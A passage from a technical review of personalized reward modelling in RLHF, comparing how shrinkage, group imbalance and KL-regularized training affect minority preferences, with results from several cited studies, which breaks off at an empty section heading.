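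On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below that existing reward model, and Reward Basis Decomposition scored 3.0 points above it. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, while Reward Basis Decomposition correctly predicted 72.5% of its training comparisons and 67% of new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to regularization. They ran LoRe without its optional penalty, so the result supports using some shrinkage rather than none, even though the gain from Reward Basis Decomposition came entirely from the shared reward.

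### Why generosity is easier to recover than taste

Every rating is evidence of how generously a person rates, but evidence of a particular taste is mixed with the effects of other differences between the answers. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people.

One study found stable differences between people in how much several features of an answer affect their ratings. The effect of length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17, in standardized units. If these effects are normally distributed, about 9% of raters prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. However, estimates from two random halves of each person's conversations correlated at only 0.02, averaged over all the features. In simulations with differences as large as those estimated, the correlation for length was only 0.044.

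That figure implies that a rater's own data should get a weight of only about 0.08 when estimating their taste for length, compared with about 0.91 when estimating the offset of a rater with 46 ratings. Raising the weight for length to one half would take roughly 65 conversations per person instead of six. But the evidence that the differences are stable depends on one statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the difference for length.

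Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between scores and rankings as the two shrinkage studies. Individual weights on the features reduced the squared error of predicted scores but lowered the accuracy of predicted rankings by only 0.02 percentage points. No kind of personal information raised that accuracy by more than 0.13 points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings raised it by 1.11. When PRISM participants returned for *PRISM-X*, they rated the personalized model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, but Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in how often participants ranked each model first.

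PRISM contains enough data to correct for how people use the rating scale, but these methods could not recover useful individual differences in what people prefer. Eldagla and colleagues' null result also depends on a single reward model's embeddings, which may not capture everything users care about.

### What an average of zero can hide

A small group could benefit a great deal without changing the average noticeably. Suppose that individual departures raise accuracy by 10 points for some users of Community Alignment and do nothing for the rest:

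| Share of users who benefit | Number among 200 users | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

The measured contribution varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so the first two cases would be hard to detect. Small losses among everyone else, caused by departures that fit noise, could cancel even the third. Some groups may also be missing from the sample. If one person in a thousand holds a particular preference, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including anyone who does. Eldagla and colleagues left out data in other languages and people with fewer than 50 usable comparisons, which may have removed some of the most unusual users.

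One result from Eldagla and colleagues bears on unusual users. In the simplest, single-direction version of the model, a departure can only stretch a user's reward or reverse it. The fitted reward was reversed in 13 of 1,000 cases (the same 200 users in each of five runs). Eldagla and colleagues judged these cases too rare to affect their conclusion about the average.

These users may truly disagree with everyone else, or their data may have been misleading. The average accuracy suggests that most had misleading data. Stretching a reward doesn't change which answer it favours, so the whole accuracy change of about −0.07 points must come from the reversed users. Spread over that 1.3% of users, it is a loss of roughly 5 points on average, from about 53% to 47%. People with truly opposite preferences would have gained from the reversal. The estimate is rough because the change varied by 0.07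 points between runs, and the 13 reversed users could still include a few real dissenters. Separate accuracy figures for the reversed users would help to identify them.

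## Do personalized reward models serve people with rare preferences worse?

Researchers can seldom tell from real rater data who holds a rare preference, so most who study this question simulate the raters. They choose each simulated person's preferences, so they know whose are rare and which answer each person really prefers. In most of these simulations, even personalized reward models are less accurate for people with rare preferences. The size of the gap depends heavily on the training method.

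### Accuracy and support rate

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. It simulates 100 users with the PersonalLLM dataset, in which ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt. A simulated user's reward is a weighted average of the ten scores, and the paper's settings put nearly all the weight on one of them. In each comparison, the user prefers the answer with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. Each user supplies 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing.

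A user's support rate is the share of other users who agree with that user's preferences, averaged over the user's comparisons. The 15 users with the lowest support rates formed the minority. In a second dataset, DSP, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of the three minority styles.

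| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, one reward for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
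| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL personalizes its reward model with the latent vectors described earlier. GPO (group preference optimization) trains an extra network to predict a person's choices from a few examples. P-RLHF learns a vector for each user, which the model takes as input along with the prompt.

On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO are less accurate for the minority than the standard loss. GPO is right only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it usually predicts the opposite of what these users want. If VPL's latent vector collapsed, as it did in other experiments, VPL would have had little more than a single reward for all users. On DSP, a model that always ranked the two common styles above the three rare ones would score about 25% for the minority. Half of the minority's comparisons are against a common style, and the model would get all of those wrong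 and about half of the rest right. The first three methods score only slightly higher, at 31% to 34%.

P-RLHF does much better, so personalization can help people with rare preferences. But its accuracy is still 19 points lower for the minority than for the majority on PersonalLLM and 9 points lower on DSP.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating users' accuracy to support rate. On PersonalLLM, accuracy was 7.7 points higher for each 10-point increase in support rate under the standard loss, and 5.2 points higher under P-RLHF.

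The minority's preferences were not much harder to learn. When the researchers continued training P-RLHF on minority users' data alone, its accuracy for those users rose to 86.7% on PersonalLLM and 82.7% on DSP, while its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% and 49.4%.

### Combining specialist models

PAFO, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, tries to give the minority some of the benefit of such a specialist without the cost to everyone else. It has four steps:

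1. Train a personalized reward model on all the data. Because the majority dominates the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on each minority group's data to produce that group's specialist.
3. For every training comparison, record the margin given by the specialist for that user's group.
4. Start from a minority specialist and train one final model on everyone's data, both to predict the users' choices and to match the recorded margins.

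In this last step, called distillation, the gradient for each comparison is proportional to the difference between the specialist's predicted probability and the final model's. If the final model matches the specialist less closely on one group, that group's comparisons automatically get more weight. The final model needs the user's identity as input, but not the user's group.

Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised minority accuracy by nearly 5 points on both datasets. Majority accuracy rose by 1.8 points on PersonalLLM and 0.3 points on DSP. When the researchers used only the majority's specialist as the teacher, instead of choosing the specialist conditionally, minority accuracy rose by only 1 point on PersonalLLM and did not improve on DSP.

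Reweighting is simpler, as it multiplies the loss on minority comparisons by a constant. It raised minority accuracy by 3 points on both datasets. It lowered majority accuracy by 2 points on DSP but raised it slightly on PersonalLLM. The fairness penalty, which discourages large differences between users, raised minority accuracy by 1 point on PersonalLLM and lowered it by half a point on DSP.

PAFO's advantage over reweighting is less certain than its advantage over the standard loss. The PersonalLLM minority has only 300 test comparisons, of which PAFO got 225 right and reweighting 220. Zhao and colleagues also tried only mild weights, from 1.1 to 1.3. With a weight of 1.3, a minority of 15% accounts for about 19% of the total weight. Giving the two groups equal influence would take a weight of 5.7, which might have helped the minority more but also done more harm to accuracy on the majority.

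### How large a majority decides a single reward

In an earlier paper, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues varied the size of the majority directly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained a single reward model on their combined choices, and tested the model on each group.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
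| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at 2:1. The majority gained about 6 points from the change, while the minority lost 22.

More data would not solve this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, the distance between the single reward's parameters and those that fit a group is at least

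ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much more the group differs from the others than they differ among themselves, and D limits the size of the features that describe an answer. The factor 1 − η also appeared in the earlier example with two groups, where it set the distance between the minority and the population mean.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, calculate when one group takes over completely. Suppose people compare T possible behaviours of a robot. For any two behaviours that people disagree about, count how many others the largest group ranks between them, and let N be the smallest such count. With unlimited data, a single reward ranks all T behaviours exactly as the largest group does once that group's share of the data exceeds

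(T − 1) / (N + T).

If the group ranks the disputed behaviours far apart, N can be as large as T − 2, and the guarantee requires only a bare majority of the data. If it ranks two of them next to each other, N is 0 and the guarantee requires nearly all of the data.

Lin and Brown also trained reward models for simulated robots on pooled data in which one group supplied ten times as many preferences as the others. The models still rewarded safe behaviour, which everyone wanted, but they gave too much reward to the speeds that only the largest group preferred.

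### Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF changes the goal of training. The usual goal is to raise the average reward over everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues instead adjust the language model to maximize

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The method follows an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges a society by the welfare of its worst-off members. To find the groups, it starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time adjusting it to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.

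The worst-off group is not necessarily the smallest, and identifying it requires rewards that are comparable between groups. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure this, because the loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves the loss unchanged but could make another group appear worst off.

The method also trains a separate reward model for each group using only that group's data, so there is no pooling across groups. This removes the pull toward the majority, but a small group's reward model may then be too noisy to be useful.

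### When pooling helps a small group

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found this weakness when they repeated the MaxMin-RLHF experiment with smaller minorities. Their alternative also aims to raise the lowest reward, but it uses everyone's data to train a shared layer that extracts K traits from an answer, then learns separate weights on those traits for each group. For a group with few comparisons, the method therefore has to learn only K weights instead of a whole reward model.

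They tested the idea on two tasks with simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted short ones, and the minority wanted positive ones that were also fairly short. In mathematics, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how well the trained language model's answers satisfied the minority. The last row is for a language model trained on the groups' true rewards.

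| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

For film reviews, the shared layer helped the minority at every share tested. The gain was largest at 1%, where the layer closed 44% of the gap to the true rewards. In mathematics, it helped at shares of 1% to 10%, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. The break-even rule predicts this kind of reversal as a group's own data grow.

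The exact crossing point is uncertain. With separate models, the mathematics score was much lower at 5% than at 1%, even though the larger minority supplied more data, so results probably vary a lot between training runs. The researchers also designed both tasks so that the groups shared some traits. A minority that shared none with the majority would have less to gain.

The majority usually benefited too. With a 1% minority, the majority's score rose from 0.445 to 0.693 on film reviews and from 0.405 to 0.598 in mathematics. In a third test, on ordinary dialogue, the majority was the worse-off group, whose score the method is supposed to protect. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

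Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a proof that sharing helps. With separate models, the upper limit on a group's estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from that group. With the shared layer, they state that the limit depends in the same way on the amount of data from all groups combined, whatever the group's size. This can't be right for very small groups, because the limit would also apply to a group with no data, whose weights can't be estimated. Everyone's data can improve the shared layer, but a group's weights still depend on its own comparisons.

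### A shared starting point

A developer can also train a starting model on everyone's data, then let each person adapt a copy. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in federated learning, where people's data stay on their own devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few people's devices, each device trains it briefly, and the server averages the results. After the last round, each person trains the shared model on their own data for a few more steps.

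The simulation had 40 people in four groups, based on whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they preferred humorous or serious ones. In the balanced version, each group had 10 people. In the unbalanced version, the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 each and the other two had 5 each. The last column below shows the average margin on comparisons that the shared model got wrong, where a more negative margin means more confident mistakes.

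| How the shared model was trained | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 10 personal steps | Average margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | 50.4% | 93.5% | −2.3 |
| Unbalanced groups | 61.8% | 61.8% | −27.0 |
| Unbalanced groups, sampled evenly | 55.0% | 92.4% | −3.7 |

When the groups were balanced, opposite preferences cancelled out, and the shared model learned to recognize the styles without strongly favouring either side. Ten steps of personal training were then enough to teach it what each person wanted. When the groups were unbalanced, the shared model strongly predicted the wrong preferences for many people. One step of personal training moved 97% of these mistakes in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

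Sampling evenly from the four groups in each round restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that imbalance caused the failure. Something besides group size also mattered, because the model adapted slowly to one of the two larger groups too, though it was as large as the group the model served best.

More shared training also reduced the problem. After 400 rounds instead of 200, the model trained on unbalanced groups reached 90.6% within ten personal steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows learning rather than preventing it.

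### Measurements with real people

There is less evidence from real raters, and it shows smaller differences. PRISM participants seldom judged the same answers, so researchers can't compute a support rate for them. *P-GenRM* (2026) instead groups them into clusters with similar inferred preferences. Its reward model is a language model that reads a few of a person's earlier choices, describes what the person seems to value, and scores new answers accordingly.

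The clusters ranged from 18 to 930 samples. Average accuracy was 65.2% with clusters weighted equally and 65.3% with samples weighted equally, so small clusters did about as well as large ones. The standard deviation of accuracy across clusters was 4 points, about what chance would produce with a hundred or so comparisons in each.

But these clusters may not capture rare preferences. A person whose tastes nobody shares still goes into some cluster, and no cluster can form around a preference that the model fails to infer. The result shows that *P-GenRM* does not underserve the small groups it identifies, but it could still underserve people whose preferences it infers incorrectly.

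Kim and colleagues also tested their method on 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Sampling evenly from inferred groups raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 64.4%, or 24 more correct predictions out of 1,700 comparisons. With two larger language models, the gains were 1.8 and 0.9 points. Nobody knows these people's true groups, so the averages don't show whether anyone with rare preferences benefited.

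People with rare preferences may be scarce in this dataset. Dong and colleagues found that the five people who had judged the most summaries each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Agreement this high leaves little room for a model to serve a minority worse. The earlier null result for individual preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment also gives no sign of a large neglected group, though an average can hide a small one.

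### Imbalance or shrinkage?

These experiments varied the groups' shares or the training method, but none varied the strength of a prior while holding the shares fixed. They are therefore more direct evidence for an effect of imbalance than of shrinkage.

The effects of imbalance and shrinkage are hard to separate because the bias, (1 − ω)d, is a product of two terms. Imbalance increases the minority's d, and shrinkage lowers ω. Imbalance would therefore do no harm to someone whose reward model used only that person's data, because ω would be 1, and shrinkage would do little harm to a group whose preferences matched the target, because d would be small.

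Changing either factor should therefore help, and both changes have worked in simulations. In their experiment, Kim and colleagues reduced d by sampling evenly. Dong and colleagues in effect raised ω to 1 by training a separate reward model for each simulated PersonalLLM user on thousands of that user's comparisons. The separate models captured the preferences of the most unusual user. A shared model with a vector for each user captured them only partly, and a single reward for everyone failed to capture them.

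Zhao and colleagues gave every user the same number of comparisons, so the minority's lower accuracy was not due to having less data per person. Shrinkage could still produce the gap, because the minority's preferences are further from the shrinkage target. But it cannot explain all of the results, since shrinking GPO's predictions all the way to the standard model's reward would have given the minority 56.7% accuracy, not 34%. GPO may have learned a shared reward that fits the majority more closely, which would also explain its slightly higher accuracy for that group.

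A direct test would keep Zhao and colleagues' simulated users and vary only the penalty on each user's departure from the shared reward. If shrinkage is lowering the minority's accuracy, a weaker penalty should raise it, at least until the noise from having only 20 comparisons per user outweighs the reduction in bias.

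## Does the effect carry through to the trained language model?

Users see only the language model's answers, so an error in the reward model affects them only if it changes those answers. Training can make the language model almost always give an answer whose reward is only slightly higher than the alternative's, but even heavy shrinkage may leave its answers unchanged. The outcome depends on whether shrinkage has reversed a preference or only weakened it, how the developer uses the reward, and which answers the language model was most likely to give before training.

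### The policy formula

If reinforcement learning reaches the exact maximum of average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call π the policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same policy.

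When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(m/β),

where m is the margin. This has the form of Bayes' rule, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. An unusual preference may therefore have to overcome two priors, one in the reward model and one in the starting model. The second applies even if the reward model is perfect.

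Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. A single reward model trained on all their votes learns a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4, so training the language model with that reward multiplies the odds of A by 4^(1/β). The table shows the resulting chance of B.

| Starting chances of A and B | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 46.5% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
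| 90/10 | 8.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.00001% |
| 10/90 | 88.7% | 69.2% | 36.0% | 0.0009% |

If the starting model favors neither answer, training with β = 1 reproduces the 80/20 split, while β = 0.1 gives the minority's answer a probability of about one in a million. In Bayesian terms, using β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same votes ten times. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example and gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

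The starting model can hurt the minority or help it. With β = 1, a 90/10 start turns the 80/20 split into about 97/3, but a 10/90 start leaves B the likelier answer even though only 20% of people prefer it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order flips when β equals the reward margin divided by the logarithm of the starting odds. For the 10/90 start, that is ln 4/ln 9, or about 0.63.

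### When shrinkage changes only the size of a margin

If shrinkage multiplies every margin m by ω, the trained odds depend on exp(ωm/β). This is the same as replacing β with β/ω, so an ω of 0.5 doubles the pull toward the starting model.

Shrinkage may or may not have much effect on the trained policy, depending partly on the starting model. Suppose a developer trains a separate policy for one user, who prefers response B to response A by a reward margin of 2, and shrinkage reduces the margin to 1. With β = 0.1, if the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, the trained policy produces B more than 99.9% of the time with either margin. But if the starting model is e¹⁵ (about 3 million) times as likely to produce A, the trained policy produces B 99.3% of the time with the true margin and 0.7% of the time with the shrunken one.

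Starting odds can be very uneven for full-length answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the relative probability of the first was often close to 0 or 1. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word or word fragment in it.

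A developer can avoid this problem with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking matters, so multiplying all the margins by the same positive number doesn't change which answer is kept. Raj's per-rater lines don't change it either, because they preserve rankings. In reinforcement learning, a rater's offset also cancels, but the slope acts like a change in β.

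Some algorithms remove the scale of the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Halving every margin therefore leaves these normalized rewards almost unchanged.

Uneven shrinkage can still slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when the answers a language model is likely to produce have similar rewards, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. In one experiment, they compressed the differences between answers' rewards in a simulated true reward without changing any ranking, then put all the rewards being compared on a common scale. Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that correctly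 ranked at most 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers.

Across the six reward models compared, the early gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. A preference that shrinkage has weakened more than others may therefore take longer to affect the policy, even if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, although best-of-N sampling does not have this delay.

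### Reversed margins and shared policies

When shrinkage reverses a margin, either method favours the answer the rater likes less. In an earlier example, a rater preferred B by a margin of 0.5, but the shrunken estimate averaged 0.25 in favour of A. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, the true margin would give B a 99.3% chance, while the shrunken one gives it 7.6%. Best-of-N sampling picks A whenever at least one of the N answers is A, which happens 99.6% of the time with eight answers. Lowering β or generating more answers makes the mistake more frequent.

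A shared policy can fail people even when the reward model describes the population correctly. In the 80/20 example with β = 1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the majority gets its preferred answer 80% of the time and the minority 20%, for an average of 68% across everyone. Lowering β to 0.1 improves the total while some people do worse, as with Stein's rule. The average rises to 80%, but the minority almost never gets its preferred answer.

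With an accurate reward model and a separate policy for each user, a small β would help the minority too, because it would concentrate each policy on the answers its user prefers. A small β harms people when it amplifies a reward that doesn't match their preferences.

A shared policy can also serve users poorly on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs cases with three answers in which the pull toward the starting model prevents the policy from favoring the best one. The pooled reward ranks the other two in the wrong order, so training puts nearly all the probability on the worse of them. Users can then benefit far less on average than they would from another policy equally close to the starting model.

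### Preference collapse and proposed corrections

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" in 2024 for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. In their opening example, preferences split 51/49 between two answers. If the developer maximizes reward with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model always gives the majority's answer. The usual penalty prevents this but brings in the starting model's bias, and any answer that had zero probability in the starting model will still have zero probability after training.

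They replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across answers. The ideal policy then makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r), so it reproduces the 80/20 split whatever the starting model favoured. Because the bonus would also make nonsense answers more likely, they apply it only to answers that the starting model is reasonably likely to produce.

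On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But answers more than doubled in length, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model, rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The policy trained with the standard method diverged from the starting model by only 0.01, so most of its mismatch with the reward model probably came from the starting model's preferences and not from amplifying a majority.

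Slocum and colleagues attribute collapse to the penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts collapse. The formula supports the second account, since collapse is complete when β is zero. But Slocum and colleagues do identify a flaw in the penalty. Because β controls both how diverse the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model, a developer cannot reduce the starting model's influence without also losing diversity.

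They separate the two, using α for diversity and β for closeness to the starting model. If a share p of people prefer an answer to the only alternative, its probability becomes proportional to

π₀^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 90/10 and is trained on the preferences of a population split 80/20 ends at about 83/17. In tests on Mistral-7B by Slocum and colleagues, their method produced more varied answers at a given level of quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to add variety. It also beat DPO by 10% on hard grade-school mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts. DPO did best on easier problems, and too large an α reduced quality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. If people disagree because some made mistakes, concentrating on the majority's answer corrects the mistakes.

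GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when two answers have equal rewards, training preserves their starting odds whatever β is. They therefore raise the rewards of good but initially unlikely answers until every answer above a quality threshold is equally probable. In the 80/20 example, this would help the minority only if B's pooled reward were above the threshold. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each answer's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards.

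Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use comparisons to estimate how preferences could be distributed in the population, then construct a policy that chooses answers in proportion to those preferences. A developer can shift the policy toward the answer that would beat every other in a pairwise vote. But even a perfectly proportional policy gives the 20% minority its preferred answer only 20% of the time. To serve that minority better, a policy would have to adapt its answers to the person asking.

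### Do minority preferences survive training?

The most controlled experiment varied the training data directly, without a learned reward model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which two groups, defined by party, education or religion, had different majority answers. They trained three language models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%, and counted how often each model's preferred answer matched each group's.

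On questions covered in training, the larger group's share of the matches exceeded its share of the data by 5.5 to 14.2 points on average, depending on the model and the type of group. The largest possible excess, averaged over the unbalanced mixtures, was 25 points. On questions not covered in training, the models generally leaned toward the larger group less than the data did.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, also amplified the majority. It uses neither a reward nor β, so the policy formula can't be the only explanation. Training sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the majority least, even though Liu and colleagues used GRPO with no penalty, which should eventually produce complete collapse. They suggest that GRPO provides little training signal when most sampled answers are the same. The formula describes where training would end, and real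 training may stop long before then.

The formula also assumes that the language model can represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, a small β pushes training toward repeating a few acceptable answers, because that is easy for a model to learn.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that the starting model acts as a prior. They took models that already favoured one party and trained them further on balanced data. Supervised fine-tuning removed the lean, but DPO left it largely intact. The formula predicts this result for DPO because balanced data imply a margin of zero, which leaves the starting odds unchanged.

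In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO causes "statistical shrinkage toward the dominant preference mode". Their alternative, P-GRPO, compares each reward with past rewards for similar users instead of with rewards for other answers to the same prompt. They tested it on choosing the next film a user would watch, rewarding the model mainly for correct choices.

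| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

P-GRPO raised average accuracy by nearly 4 points but narrowed the gap by only about 1, which is weak evidence that GRPO had been suppressing minorities in particular. Wang and colleagues define GRPO as comparing answers for the same user, so it doesn't directly average rewards across users. VPL was about as accurate as P-GRPO on average, but its gap was twice as large.

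A better reward model may also make little difference to the final answers. In the dialogue test where sharing data raised a 1% minority's average score, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the trained model's win rate by the minority's standard was 34%, compared with 33% with separate reward models.

Evidence from real raters is more limited. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a small Llama model trained with DPO and found that education groups with few raters in PRISM and Community Alignment tended to have smaller preference margins than average. Averages for such small groups are noisy, and a smaller margin does not necessarily mean that the model favours the wrong answer.

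### What a strong pull toward the starting model costs

The main argument for a large β is that it limits the damage from mistakes in the reward model. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, training multiplies that answer's odds by about 22,000 when β is 0.1 but by only 2.7 when β is 1. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall if training continued long enough. This protection matters most for a policy based on one person's few ratings, because the reward model's errors are likely to be large.

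*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the protection can fail when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are too common. A policy can then earn a very high reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

A large β also weakens the influence of correct rewards. In the earlier example, where the starting model was 3 million times as likely to produce A, a user's true margin of 2 in favour of B gave B a 99.3% chance with β = 0.1. With β = 1, the chance is about two in a million, even though the reward model is right. A large β does much less harm to people whose preferred answers the starting model already produces often, even if few others share their preferences.

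## How can unusual but correct feedback be told apart from error?

The shrinkage formula doesn't distinguish a person with rare preferences from one who clicked carelessly. If they gave the same number of ratings and their averages are equally far from μ, the formula moves both averages toward μ by the same amount. To protect only the person with rare preferences, a developer needs other evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what it means for feedback to be correct.

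### Two meanings of "correct"

Feedback can be correct in the sense that it faithfully reports what the rater wants. If someone who likes short answers picks the shorter one, the choice is correct even if few people share that taste. Other raters' votes can't show whether the choice reflects what this person wants, so the evidence has to come from the same person. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes.

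Feedback can also be correct as a judgment of fact or skill, such as whether a program runs or a dose is safe. Consistency is weak evidence of correctness here, because people can repeat the same mistake. Better evidence is a known answer, a later outcome, or a relevant expert's opinion.

Many ratings mix unusual but correct judgments with errors. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight psychiatric clinicians rate five possible answers to each of 57 deliberately ambiguous questions about triage and documentation. They treated most disagreement as legitimate, since some experts are stricter than others, and kept even the questions with the lowest agreement. But most questions also had one or two answers that were objectively wrong, such as a billing code that didn't apply. One expert identified these, and the researchers set their probability to zero.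 This removed the errors and kept the differences of opinion, but it relied on one person's judgment to distinguish them.

### Why single votes cannot decide

Suppose 100 raters each compare two answers once, and 70 pick A while 30 pick B. We can't tell from these votes whether the raters share the same uncertainty, with everyone picking A with probability 0.7, or firmly disagree, with 70 people who would always pick A and 30 who would always pick B.

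A developer can tell shared uncertainty from firm disagreement by asking the same people again. When ratings split 70/30, raters who share the same uncertainty will match their own earlier answers 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while raters who firmly disagree with each other will always match theirs. Comparing different raters doesn't help, because two chosen at random agree 58% of the time in both cases.

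Real raters are probably somewhere in between. If each rater has a personal probability p of picking A, and p averages 0.7, then

expected self-agreement = 0.58 + 2 × (variance of p between raters).

If 70% of votes favor one response and p is each person's probability of voting for it, the variance of p can't exceed 0.21. It reaches that maximum when no one ever changes their vote. If people repeated their own vote 79% of the time when asked again, half of the variation in votes would come from stable differences between people.

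Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it when they see the comparison again, and those who always click the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the sides. A third possible explanation for the split is that everyone prefers A and 30% of the votes are slips. Independent slips would also give 58% self-agreement, so repeats can't distinguish them from shared uncertainty.

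### Rater-error models

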